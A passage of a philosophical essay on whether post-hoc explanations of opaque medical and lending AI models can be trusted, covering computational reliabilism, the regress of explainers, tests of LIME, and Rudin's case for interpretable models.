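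Durán and Jongsma's account of opacity makes transparency a very demanding standard. Programmers deliberately hide details from each other so that they can build on each other's work. Someone who writes a program to display blood tests does not need to know how the computer stores the haemoglobin value. By this standard, nearly all software is partly opaque, including the spreadsheet a hospital uses to calculate doses. Durán and Jongsma don't want doctors to give up software, so they need another reason to trust it.

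### Reliability instead of transparency

Their reason is computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the believer can explain that process. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) applies this view to algorithms and holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system produced it. Durán counts a system as reliable if most of its outputs would be true across a suitable range of cases, not merely if most have been true so far.

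People judge whether a system is reliable by looking for what Durán calls reliability indicators. One type concerns technical performance, such as error rates, comparisons with clinical data and the past success of similar methods. Durán's example of a system that lacked these indicators is the Therac-25, a machine whose software gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from harming a patient.

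A second type concerns scientific practice, including whether suitable experts helped build the system and whether it fits established knowledge. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. When they gave the photographs random labels and trained it again, its accuracy was only 48%, so the original network had probably found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still considers the original network unreliable, because "criminal" is a legal and social category and the network used no theory or evidence about crime.

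The third type is social and depends on whether a system's results hold up in debate among scientists. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against other viruses. The team behind the proposal largely agreed, and later laboratory tests supported the drug's use.

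Computational reliabilism answers the trust regress by holding that someone can have grounds to believe an explainer without a further explanation. A doctor may believe a heatmap, for example, if the program that drew it is reliable for models of that kind. This also counts against Durán and Jongsma's own argument, because if a model can earn trust without being transparent, so can the program that explains it. They could still object that many explainers have not earned this trust, but testing particular tools could answer that objection.

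Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. They say computational reliabilism doesn't require it, but they also call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. If it were necessary, the regress would return, because P would have to be transparent before anyone could call it reliable. Their position is more defensible if transparency is one useful indicator of reliability among several. They admit that the relation between transparency and computational reliabilism needs more work.

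### Who vouches for the indicators?

One objection is that the indicators need support too, since a validation study depends on the quality of its data and an expert's approval depends on the expert's competence. A strict reliabilist can reply that the doctor doesn't have to know any of this, because Durán's definition requires the system to be reliable but doesn't require the doctor to have shown that it is.

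This stops the regress, but it doesn't help the doctor choose a tool. Suppose two doctors use different explainers, only one of which is reliable, and have read equally encouraging brochures about them. According to the definition, only the doctor with the reliable explainer is justified in believing its heatmaps, but neither doctor can tell who that is. To find out, they would need the indicators, and would then have to ask how good those are.

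But the questions about indicators don't have to continue in the same way. Someone who doubts a validation study can look at what happened to the patients in it. Those outcomes are observed rather than produced by another opaque algorithm, and a fault in the explainer's software can't affect them. Observations can also be wrong, but for different reasons. Durán claims no more than this. No single indicator guarantees reliability, indicators can conflict or go out of date, and Durán leaves open how to weigh them.

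Durán reports a different problem, raised by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, that a system may be right most of the time and still make rare but serious errors. If a program calculates the right chemotherapy dose for 999 patients in 1,000 and a fatal dose for the other, it meets the definition of a reliable system, but few hospitals would use it. Similarly, an explainer that usually marks the right features could fail on exactly the unusual diagnoses that make a doctor ask for an explanation.

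Inkeri Koskinen argues that scientists must be able to trust each other, which requires someone who can answer for the choices behind a result. If a researcher sorts data with an opaque classifier, nobody can say which criteria it used for each case. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) replies that this requirement would rule out trusting scientists as well. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to the plaques on a scan and cite years of training and a good record. But irrelevant features of the scan may have influenced the diagnosis without the radiologist noticing, and nobody can look inside the radiologist's mind to check.

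Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, make the same comparison. The comparison shows that full transparency is too much to demand, but not that any particular explainer deserves as much trust as a radiologist. People have had a long time to learn when radiologists go wrong, but much less experience with explainers. Peters also asks for more than reliability, including expert monitoring of the system and explanations that are sufficiently faithful to it.

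People can trust a medicine without understanding how it works. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out in *Justifiability and AI* that doctors still don't fully know how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that supervise them. Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding is not enough for trust. In their example, a simple and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating donated organs makes patients who drive red sports cars less likely to get one, so anyone who understood the algorithm would trust it less.

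In the paracetamol example, trust in the drug depends partly on trust in the regulator. Babic and colleagues accept that approval would not create trust if the public thought the regulator didn't care about safety. Someone would then have to investigate the regulator's staff, rules and past decisions, but that wouldn't require a model of a model.

### Checks that need no second explainer

Peters lists several ways to check whether the features an explainer highlights affect the model. Developers can mask the features and see whether the model's performance drops, or change one and see whether the model's answer changes. They can add noise or use different parts of the data to see whether the explanation stays the same, and they can compare several explainers or several models trained on the same data.

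Some of these checks are more informative than others. LIME and SHAP both approximate a model by adding up the contributions of its features, so they may agree because they share a mistake. An explanation can also be stable across repeated runs and wrong every time. Changing the input is a better check because it tests the explanation's claim directly. If snow made the classifier answer "wolf", as LIME's output suggests, replacing the snow with grass should usually change the answer. The tester only has to run the classifier on the new photograph.

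Even removing a feature to test an explanation can mislead, because the model may react to a clumsy alteration instead of the missing feature. Researchers led by Alex DeGrave addressed this problem in a study of networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Explanations of the networks' outputs highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The researchers swapped these markers between positive and negative images, then did the same with random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers changed the output far more than swapping the patches, so the alteration alone could not account for the effect.

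People can also test an explainer on a target whose workings they already know, as Méloux and colleagues did with their simulated systems. For LIME, some of these tests need only arithmetic. LIME passes easily if the target is linear and uses few enough switches, because it can then reproduce the target exactly.

A staircase lamp with a wall switch at the top and another at the bottom is a harder test. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Suppose both are up, so the lamp is off, and LIME has to explain why. It fits the function

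$$g(z_1, z_2) = a + b_1 z_1 + b_2 z_2,$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down, and the output is 1 if the lamp is on. There are only four possible cases. If they all count equally, the best fit has $b_1 = b_2 = 0$, so LIME reports that neither switch matters, although nothing else does. This happens because pushing a switch up turns the lamp on in half the cases and off in the other half.

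The result depends on how heavily LIME weights cases close to the original. With weights of 1 for the actual case, 0.5 for each case with one switch down and 0.1 for the case with both down, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are both −0.6. As the weight of the last case approaches zero, $b_1$ and $b_2$ approach −1, which correctly indicates that pushing either switch down would turn the lamp on. A tester can therefore learn when LIME fails, and which setting to change, without using a second tool to explain LIME.

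Targets with known workings tend to be simple, so an explainer that passes tests on them may still fail on a large neural network. Durán gives a similar warning about IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. After its success in the United States, hospitals in South Korea and Denmark found that only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors.

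Testers can also run an explainer on a model that has learned nothing. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which explainers produced intuitively reassuring explanations of untrained models. A doctor who finds a heatmap convincing because it looks sensible should know that a heatmap for an untrained model can look sensible too.

Hatherley and colleagues describe an experiment by Malin Eiband's team in which people reported trusting explanations that contained no information about as much as genuine ones. Measuring people's performance is more useful than measuring their trust. In a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also had heatmaps. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In other studies, explanations made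 people working with AI perform worse. A gain in accuracy is a good reason to use the heatmaps, but it doesn't prove that they show what the model relied on.

The strongest check is a proof, which is possible if the target model is a formula that someone can write down. The invented bank approves applicants with income over 40 and debt under 10, or with savings over 100. One explanation is that Alice's income of 35 and savings of 20 guarantee a refusal, whatever her debt. Her income rules out the first route to approval and her savings rule out the second, so the explanation is correct in every case it covers. A computer can check such a proof step by step. The program that found the explanation can be arbitrarily complicated, because only the checker has to be trustworthy, and a checker can be small enough for people to read.

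The result still depends on trusting the checker and the computer it runs on, and on assuming that the formula really is the bank's model. These assumptions are much weaker than assuming that a heatmap is right. A large neural network can also be written as a formula, but proving anything useful about it usually takes too long.

### Can an inaccurate explanation still be worth believing?

So far, the doctor has needed evidence that the explanation matches the model. But a simple explanation of a complicated model will usually be wrong about some cases. Because LIME approximates the model only near one case, two loan applicants may get quite different explanations of the same model. Babic and colleagues conclude that such explanations are after-the-fact rationalisations of a decision and add little to anyone's understanding of how the model works.

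Oh and Jin, whose argument about science comes up below, borrow from the philosopher Will Fleisher the idea that an explanation is a model of a model. Fleisher uses it to defend explanations like LIME's. Scientists often learn from idealisations, which are models that misrepresent something on purpose. For example, the ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT,$$

relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of an amount $n$ of gas, with $R$ a constant. It treats the molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract each other. Neither is true, and physicists have a more accurate equation. But students who learn the simple law still come to understand why a sealed container of gas has a higher pressure when it gets hotter.

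An idealisation can make a model simple enough to follow, as a linear model is easier to follow than a neural network. It can also set something to zero to show that it makes no important difference. The ideal gas law does this with the forces between molecules, and LIME does it with most of its switches. Sometimes an idealisation leaves out things that do matter, so that a pattern stands out. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food with a model in which infinitely many bats reproduce without sex, which makes it possible to see how sharing is beneficial in the long run. Similarly, LIME leaves out large changes to an application because applicants mostly want to know about small ones.

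This is a good answer to the claim that an inaccurate explanation can't give any understanding, but it is less help with the trust regress. A bad explanation can also be simple, set things to zero and leave things out. The gas law is useful because physicists know when it works, roughly when the gas is thin and not too cold. Similarly, Bob's rule about income is exactly right for applicants who owe less than 10 and have savings of 100 or less. If Alice doesn't know those limits, she can't tell whether the rule is an idealisation or a mistake.

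Under this defence, people therefore have to vouch only for an explanation's accuracy within a known range, not for its complete accuracy. They still have to test the explanation to establish that range. Fleisher accepts this, and holds that people should judge explanation models as scientists judge other models, partly by how well they predict.

### From the model to the world

Even a well-tested explainer may not help a doctor understand a disease. Alice asked about the bank's model, but scientists and doctors often study a model that predicts a disease to learn about the disease itself. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it are not enough for this, however good they are. Reliability tests compare the model's predictions with what happens, and faithfulness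 tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither test checks whether the model reaches its answers the way the world produces them.

DeGrave's X-ray networks are the simplest case. The positive and negative images came from different sources and had different markers. The explanations correctly showed that the networks used these markers, and showed their use of cloudy patches in the lungs in the same way. People could tell which feature was a sign of the disease only because they knew about radiology and where the images came from. When researchers tested the networks at new hospitals, where the markers no longer indicated the diagnosis, the networks lost about half their performance.

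A test at new hospitals would not catch every such mistake. Suppose, as Oh and Jin do, that all hospitals always X-ray sick patients in one position and healthy patients in another. One model detects the illness and another detects the position. They give the same answer for every patient, so no amount of ordinary data can show which is better. An X-ray of a sick patient in the healthy patients' position would distinguish them, but since this never happens in ordinary practice, someone would have to suspect that position matters and arrange the test.

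Finally, Oh and Jin consider a model that is right about everything. One program might predict eclipses by calculating orbits, and another by looking them up in a complete table. Both would be perfectly reliable. A faithful explanation of the second is that it found the date in the table, but that doesn't explain why there will be an eclipse. A scientist whose program happened to calculate orbits would get a true account of eclipses from its explanation. But the owner of the table would also have perfect predictions and a faithful explanation, so these can't be what justifies the scientist's belief.

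Researchers could build known causes into the model from the start. Oh and Jin reply that the explanation would then return what the researchers had put in. The model could still work differently from the world at finer levels of detail than the researchers had specified.

Oh and Jin's argument is convincing about mechanisms but seems too strong when they also apply it to what-if relations. If a model's predictions matched the world even when experimenters set the inputs themselves, then a correct answer to "What would the model predict if this input were different?" would also be correct about the world. The scientist would still need experimental evidence of that match, so Oh and Jin are right that outside evidence is necessary. They also accept that explanations of models can suggest hypotheses, provided other evidence makes the hypotheses worth testing.

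Their conclusion limits which of the doctor's beliefs reliabilism can justify. The model's good record may justify believing its diagnosis, and a separate good record for the explainer may justify believing that a patch of the X-ray led to that diagnosis. But the two records together don't justify believing that the patch shows the disease.

### Could an endless chain support anything?

Someone might reject all these ways to stop the regress and insist that every explainer needs its own explainer. Philosophers have long argued about whether such a chain of reasons could support anything. C. I. Lewis held that calling something probable presupposes that something else is certain, so a chain of merely probable reasons has to end somewhere. Hans Reichenbach disagreed. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reject two objections to such endless chains in *Probabilistic Justification and the Regress Problem*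 (2008), and in *Fading Foundations* (2017) they develop the idea that good reasons usually make a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it.

To apply this to explainers, let $p_n$ be the probability that explainer number $n$ is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explainer has a 0.95 chance of being sound if the next one is sound, and a 0.10 chance if the next one isn't. Then

$$p_n = 0.95\,p_{n+1} + 0.10\,(1 - p_{n+1}) = 0.10 + 0.85\,p_{n+1}.$$

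Replacing $p_{n+1}$ by the same expression for the explainer after it, and continuing without end, gives

$$p_1 = 0.10\,(1 + 0.85 + 0.85^2 + \cdots) = \frac{0.10}{1 - 0.85} = \frac{0.10}{0.15} \approx 0.67.$$

The probability that the first explainer is sound is therefore about two thirds, even though no explainer in the chain is certainly sound. The table shows what happens in a finite chain if the last explainer is certainly sound or certainly unsound.

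| Steps from the first explainer to the last | First is sound, if the last is sound | First is sound, if the last is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

As the chain grows, the last explainer matters less, which is the fading in the book's title. After 50 steps it makes almost no difference. The first explainer can therefore have a definite probability above zero even if the chain is unfinished.

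The first explainer's support comes from the 0.10 chance that each explainer is sound even if the next one is not. Without that chance, each step would multiply the probability by 0.95. After 50 steps, the first explainer's probability of being sound would be only 0.08, even if the last one were certainly sound, and in an endless chain it would be zero. If the chance were 0.50 instead of 0.10, the endless chain would give a probability of 0.91.

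An explainer that nobody has vouched for could realistically still be right. Whether LIME's arithmetic is correct doesn't depend on whether anyone has a good tool for explaining LIME. The strict form of the trust regress leaves out this possibility by assuming that such an explainer has no support at all.

The calculation assumes that the same two numbers apply at every level, but not that the levels are independent. The numbers could vary without changing the main result, as long as the influence of the far end still fades to nothing. It doesn't fade if soundness passes down the chain almost perfectly. In the extreme case, where each explainer is sound exactly when the next one is, they all have the same probability of being sound, and the chain doesn't determine that probability.

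A more serious question is how anyone would know the two numbers. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* accepts that endlessly many statements like "this is probable if that is true" could plausibly justify a belief. But it argues that this is compatible with foundationalism, the view that justification rests on some beliefs that need no further reasons. Atkinson and Peijnenburg think such a regress conflicts with foundationalism. If people have to know the conditional probabilities without deriving them from further reasons, they look very much like a foundation.

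For explainers, the numbers would have to come from applying many explainers to targets with known workings, and counting how often a tool was sound when the tool used to explain it was sound and when it wasn't. Anyone who could do that could also test the first explainer directly. If it passed, the doctor would probably have better grounds for believing it than an endless chain that gives it a probability of two thirds would provide.

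## Could the chain be avoided from the start?

The new-model regress begins when people are given a separate explanation of a model they can't read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes using models people can read instead. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that even the most complicated network already has an explanation, and that tools such as LIME only make that explanation easier to understand. Either idea, if it worked, might prevent the chain from starting.

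### The case against separate explanations

Rudin argues that an explanation model can't perfectly match the black box it explains. If it did, it would be a readable version of the black box, and people could use it instead. So any explanation that people still need alongside a black box must be wrong somewhere. Rudin concludes that nobody can trust an explanation that is wrong 10% of the time if they don't know when it is wrong.

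This is a good argument against explanations meant to cover every case, but some explanations are narrower. "An income of 35 and savings of 20 guarantee a refusal" is exactly true of the invented bank's model, but it isn't a copy of the model because it covers only people with the same income and savings as Alice.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, and if COMPAS uses them nonlinearly, a linear model may fail to separate their effects from that of race.

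On data from Broward County, Florida, a program called CORELS found a list of rules about as accurate as COMPAS:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

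CORELS searches for the list $m$ with the smallest value of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{m(x_i)\neq y_i\} + \lambda \,\text{size}(m),$$

where the first term is the share of the $n$ training cases that the list gets wrong, and the size is the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

COMPAS requires more than 130 facts about each person. Rudin points out that if staff enter 1% of them wrongly, most forms will contain a mistake. If mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one, compared with 3% for a form that asks only for age, sex and previous offences.

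### Why an accurate readable model might exist

Rudin doesn't claim that the world is simple. The argument concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is close to the lowest available:

$$\{\,m \in \mathcal{F} : L(m) \le L_{\text{best}} + \theta\,\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of models under consideration, $L$ is the error and $\theta$ is the extra error people will accept. The statistician Leo Breiman had named the underlying effect after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Rudin argues that if many different models are about equally accurate, a simpler function can probably approximate at least one of them closely, and that simpler function would then be in the set too.

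Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why the set is often large. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on luck, so even the best model makes many mistakes. If it is right 80% of the time, a test on 1,000 borrowers measures its accuracy only to within about 2.5 percentage points, so many models will be practically tied. At 99% accuracy, the margin would be about 0.6 points, and fewer models would be tied.

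Rudin ran into this problem when predicting fires and explosions under New York's manholes from old and messy records. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate a probability. The power engineers could read the simpler model, so they could help the team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults made the predictions more accurate.

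The argument is weaker for photographs. Luck plays little part in whether a picture shows a chair, and Rudin accepts that very complicated networks dominate work on images and language.

### How often readable models are good enough

Watson and Floridi reply that there is no guarantee that the Rashomon set for a given task contains a readable model. They cite the no free lunch theorem, which implies roughly that a method that does well on one class of problems must do badly on another. They acknowledge that this applies to black boxes too. The theorem also covers every conceivable problem, so it doesn't show how many of the problems people actually face have an accurate readable model, which only experiments can establish.

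Most of the evidence concerns tables of data, with a row for each person and a column for each feature. One readable option is a generalised additive model (GAM), which draws a curve for each feature and adds up their values:

$$f(x) = a + s_1(x_1) + s_2(x_2) + \cdots + s_d(x_d).$$

The curve for age might show the risk of another arrest falling through early adulthood and then levelling off. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), GAMs remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. They lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on several features acting together. The staircase lamp is a simple example, because no sum of one curve per switch can describe it. Adding a surface for each pair of features works for two switches, but not for three that each reverse the lamp's state.

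Newer readable models have narrowed the accuracy gap with black boxes. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network built to be interpretable. The network was more accurate than standard interpretable models on nearly every dataset tested. It equalled all the standard black boxes on two datasets and was slightly less accurate than the best of them on another.

A model can also be called readable even if hardly anyone can interpret it. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, notes that the surfaces in a GAM with pairs of features can be plotted but are often too irregular to interpret or to check against expert knowledge. Koike restricts each surface to a simple, smooth hill. On six benchmarks, the resulting models were about as accurate as ordinary GAMs and slightly less accurate than models with unrestricted surfaces.

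*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* maintains that readable models can't adequately handle many real problems. It also reports an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average outcome, even if nobody can read it. But in 2018 Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes task that needed a complete black box. It seems plausible that diagnosis from a table of blood tests doesn't need one, but less so for diagnosis from an X-ray.

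For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. Such a network might identify a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training photographs. So far, these networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. But the network learns its own measure of resemblance, so someone can still ask why it treats two heads as alike.

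Watson and Floridi's other objection is that a company can keep a readable model secret. COMPAS may be an example, since its documentation suggests that people could understand it if its owner published it. Rudin sees policy as the only way around the problem, and suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists.

### Does reading the model directly stop the regress?

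Suppose the bank publishes its rule and Alice reads it. She no longer needs Bob or his model $g$, but she still has to learn the rule, and her learned version is a model $h$. If she remembers the income limit as 45, her predictions again form a new function, and Ravi's friend can ask why she predicts a refusal. The chain starts as before, but with one fewer source of error.

Removing that source of error doesn't always reduce the total. In the earlier example, Alice mispredicted the bank's full rule 20% of the time. With "income over 40", Bob's errors (10%) and hers (4%) would make her wrong about the bank at most 14% of the time. A model that is readable but hard to learn can lead its reader to make more errors than a simpler, less accurate explanation would.

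Readers can also misinterpret a short model. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, look for the smallest sets of features that guarantee an output whatever values the other features take. The CORELS list predicts an arrest for a 30-year-old man with five previous offences because he has more than three. His offences would guarantee that prediction at any age, since the earlier rules, which mention age, also predict an arrest. But someone working down the list would first note that he is not between 18 and 20 or between 21 and 23, so his age would seem to be part of the reason. If the list had 100 rules that each predicted an arrest, the reasons for a prediction from the last one could include 99 irrelevant conditions.

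Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that this redundancy has no upper limit in decision trees and is common in practice in both trees and rule lists. They still think such models are worth using, because a program can usually find a minimal set of reasons quickly. But that set is again a separate explanation, although a provably correct one.

A published model helps a chain because Alice2 and everyone after her can consult the bank's rule instead of relying on Alice's memory. If they all apply it without mistakes, every $h$ equals $f$ and no new function arises.

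It's too late to avoid the chain this way if a black box has already refused Alice. A readable replacement, like a student model trained on the black box's outputs, might have approved her, so it can't explain the refusal.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, objects that a readable model is also a simplification, though of the world rather than of another model. Oh argues that people who accept an imperfect model of a disease can also accept an imperfect explanation of a network. This is a reasonable reply for scientists, who want to learn about the disease and have to check their conclusions against it in either case. It doesn't help Alice, because she wants to know about the bank's decision, and if the bank uses a readable rule, that rule is exactly what decided her case.

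### Explanations too complicated to understand

Erasmus and colleagues start from the standard philosophical accounts of scientific explanation. In one, from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, to explain something is to deduce it from particular facts and at least one law. For example, a steel ball's movement across a table can be deduced from the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone has brought a magnet near the ball. Adding the friction, the distance and more detailed laws makes the explanation harder to understand, but the conclusion still follows from the premises.

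They apply this to an 18-layer network that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The premises list every weight in the network, its structure, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the network picks the most probable class. The classification then follows by arithmetic. No doctor could take in such an explanation, but Erasmus and colleagues hold that it is still an explanation, however complex. They argue the same for explanations that cite statistical laws, causal processes or mechanisms. On their view, people who ask for an explanation of a network usually already have one but lack understanding.

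Interpretation, in their sense, means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. They call the original explanation the interpretandum and the new one the interpretans. A total interpretation changes every part of the explanation, including the thing being explained, while a partial one keeps some part the same, as when someone finds a shorter proof of the same conclusion from the same premises.

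An interpretation is local if the new explanation covers only some of the original's cases, and global otherwise. It is approximate if the new explanation gives similar results to the original, and isomorphic if it has the same structure in a different form. Erasmus and colleagues class Watson and Floridi's game as a total and approximate interpretation.

To illustrate a local interpretation, they use a network that has learned to return the absolute value of a number. The function $f(x) = |x|$ explains all the outputs, but for positive inputs the simpler $g(x) = x$ works just as well. An approximate interpretation might use $x^2$, which differs from $|x|$ by at most 0.25 between −1 and 1 but gives 100 instead of 10 when $x = 10$.

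The result of an interpretation is also an explanation, so someone who finds it difficult can ask for another interpretation. Chains are therefore an ordinary part of explaining things. The table extends the absolute-value example, assuming the network calculates $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$.

| Explanation of the output | How it comes from the one before | Where it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$ | Starting point | Every input |
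| The distance of the input from zero | Isomorphic | Every input |
| For positive inputs, the same as the input | Local | Every positive input |
| The same as the input | Somebody drops the restriction | Zero and positive inputs only |

The last step looks harmless, since it removes only three words, but it produces a false claim about every negative input.

### What must connect one explanation to the next?

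A total interpretation explains something different from what the original explanation did, so Erasmus and colleagues ask how the two must be related for understanding one to help someone understand the other. They answer that approximation and isomorphism each give some reason to expect this help, but neither guarantees it, because understanding also depends on the person.

The same question applies to every link in Watson and Floridi's chain. When Alice and the bank both approve Cara, "her income is over 45" is the reason for Alice's prediction and roughly part of the bank's reason too. But when the two disagree, as in Ravi's case, an explanation of Alice's prediction can't explain the bank's decision.

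Some relations can be repeated with less loss than others. A series of isomorphic interpretations, like a series of exact translations, preserves the structure of the first explanation. A series of local interpretations stays correct if everyone remembers the restrictions, though it may end up covering only a single case. In a series of approximate interpretations, the errors can add up.

Accuracy alone doesn't make a link useful. Someone who understands a sentence in English may not understand an exact translation of it. Erasmus and colleagues also note that when researchers convert useful networks into decision trees, the trees tend to be very large. A smaller tree is easier to follow but less accurate. A tree that matches the network almost perfectly loses the simplicity gained by approximating, so it can help only if people find trees in general easier to understand than networks.

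### Is an explanation that nobody understands an explanation?

Pragmatists about explanation, such as van Fraassen and Achinstein, could reject the proposal. If explaining means answering someone's question in a way they can use, a list of millions of weights explains nothing to a doctor. The network would have no explanation until someone produced an understandable one.

Erasmus and colleagues reply that understanding requires an explanation plus something else, such as a person's ability to grasp it. This ability varies, so the engineer who built a network may understand an explanation that baffles a radiologist. They prefer to say that both have the same explanation but only the engineer understands it. People can also explain things they don't yet understand, as students often do while learning.

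This shows that their way of using the words is coherent, but it doesn't refute the pragmatists. The claim that understanding requires an explanation doesn't imply that an explanation can exist without understanding. A pragmatist can accept the claim and add that an explanation also requires an audience who could understand it. The student's recited answer would then count as an explanation for the teacher but not for the student.

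Páez raises a different objection, that the proposal's central claim is either trivial or false. If an explanation is whatever produced the output, every output has one, and the claim is trivial. If an explanation is a true description that somebody can give, Páez thinks that networks often have none. One of his reasons is that many different settings of the weights would fit the training data equally well, so nobody can verify which setting produced an output. This seems wrong for a network whose owner has its weights in a file, because the owner can read the weights the network uses, even if others might have worked as well.

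Páez has a better objection to calling the weights a law. Hempel required laws to be general, but a list of weights describes only one network. Erasmus and colleagues could drop the word "law" and keep the deduction, since the arithmetic would not change. They would need a new account of why such a deduction explains anything, however, whereas their aim was to show that the existing accounts already apply.

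The dispute affects where a chain of explanations begins. For Erasmus and colleagues, the bank's full calculation is the first explanation, and Bob's rule about income is an interpretation of it. For a pragmatist, the rule may be the first explanation Alice receives. Either way, she learns from it, so her friend can still ask about the model she has formed.
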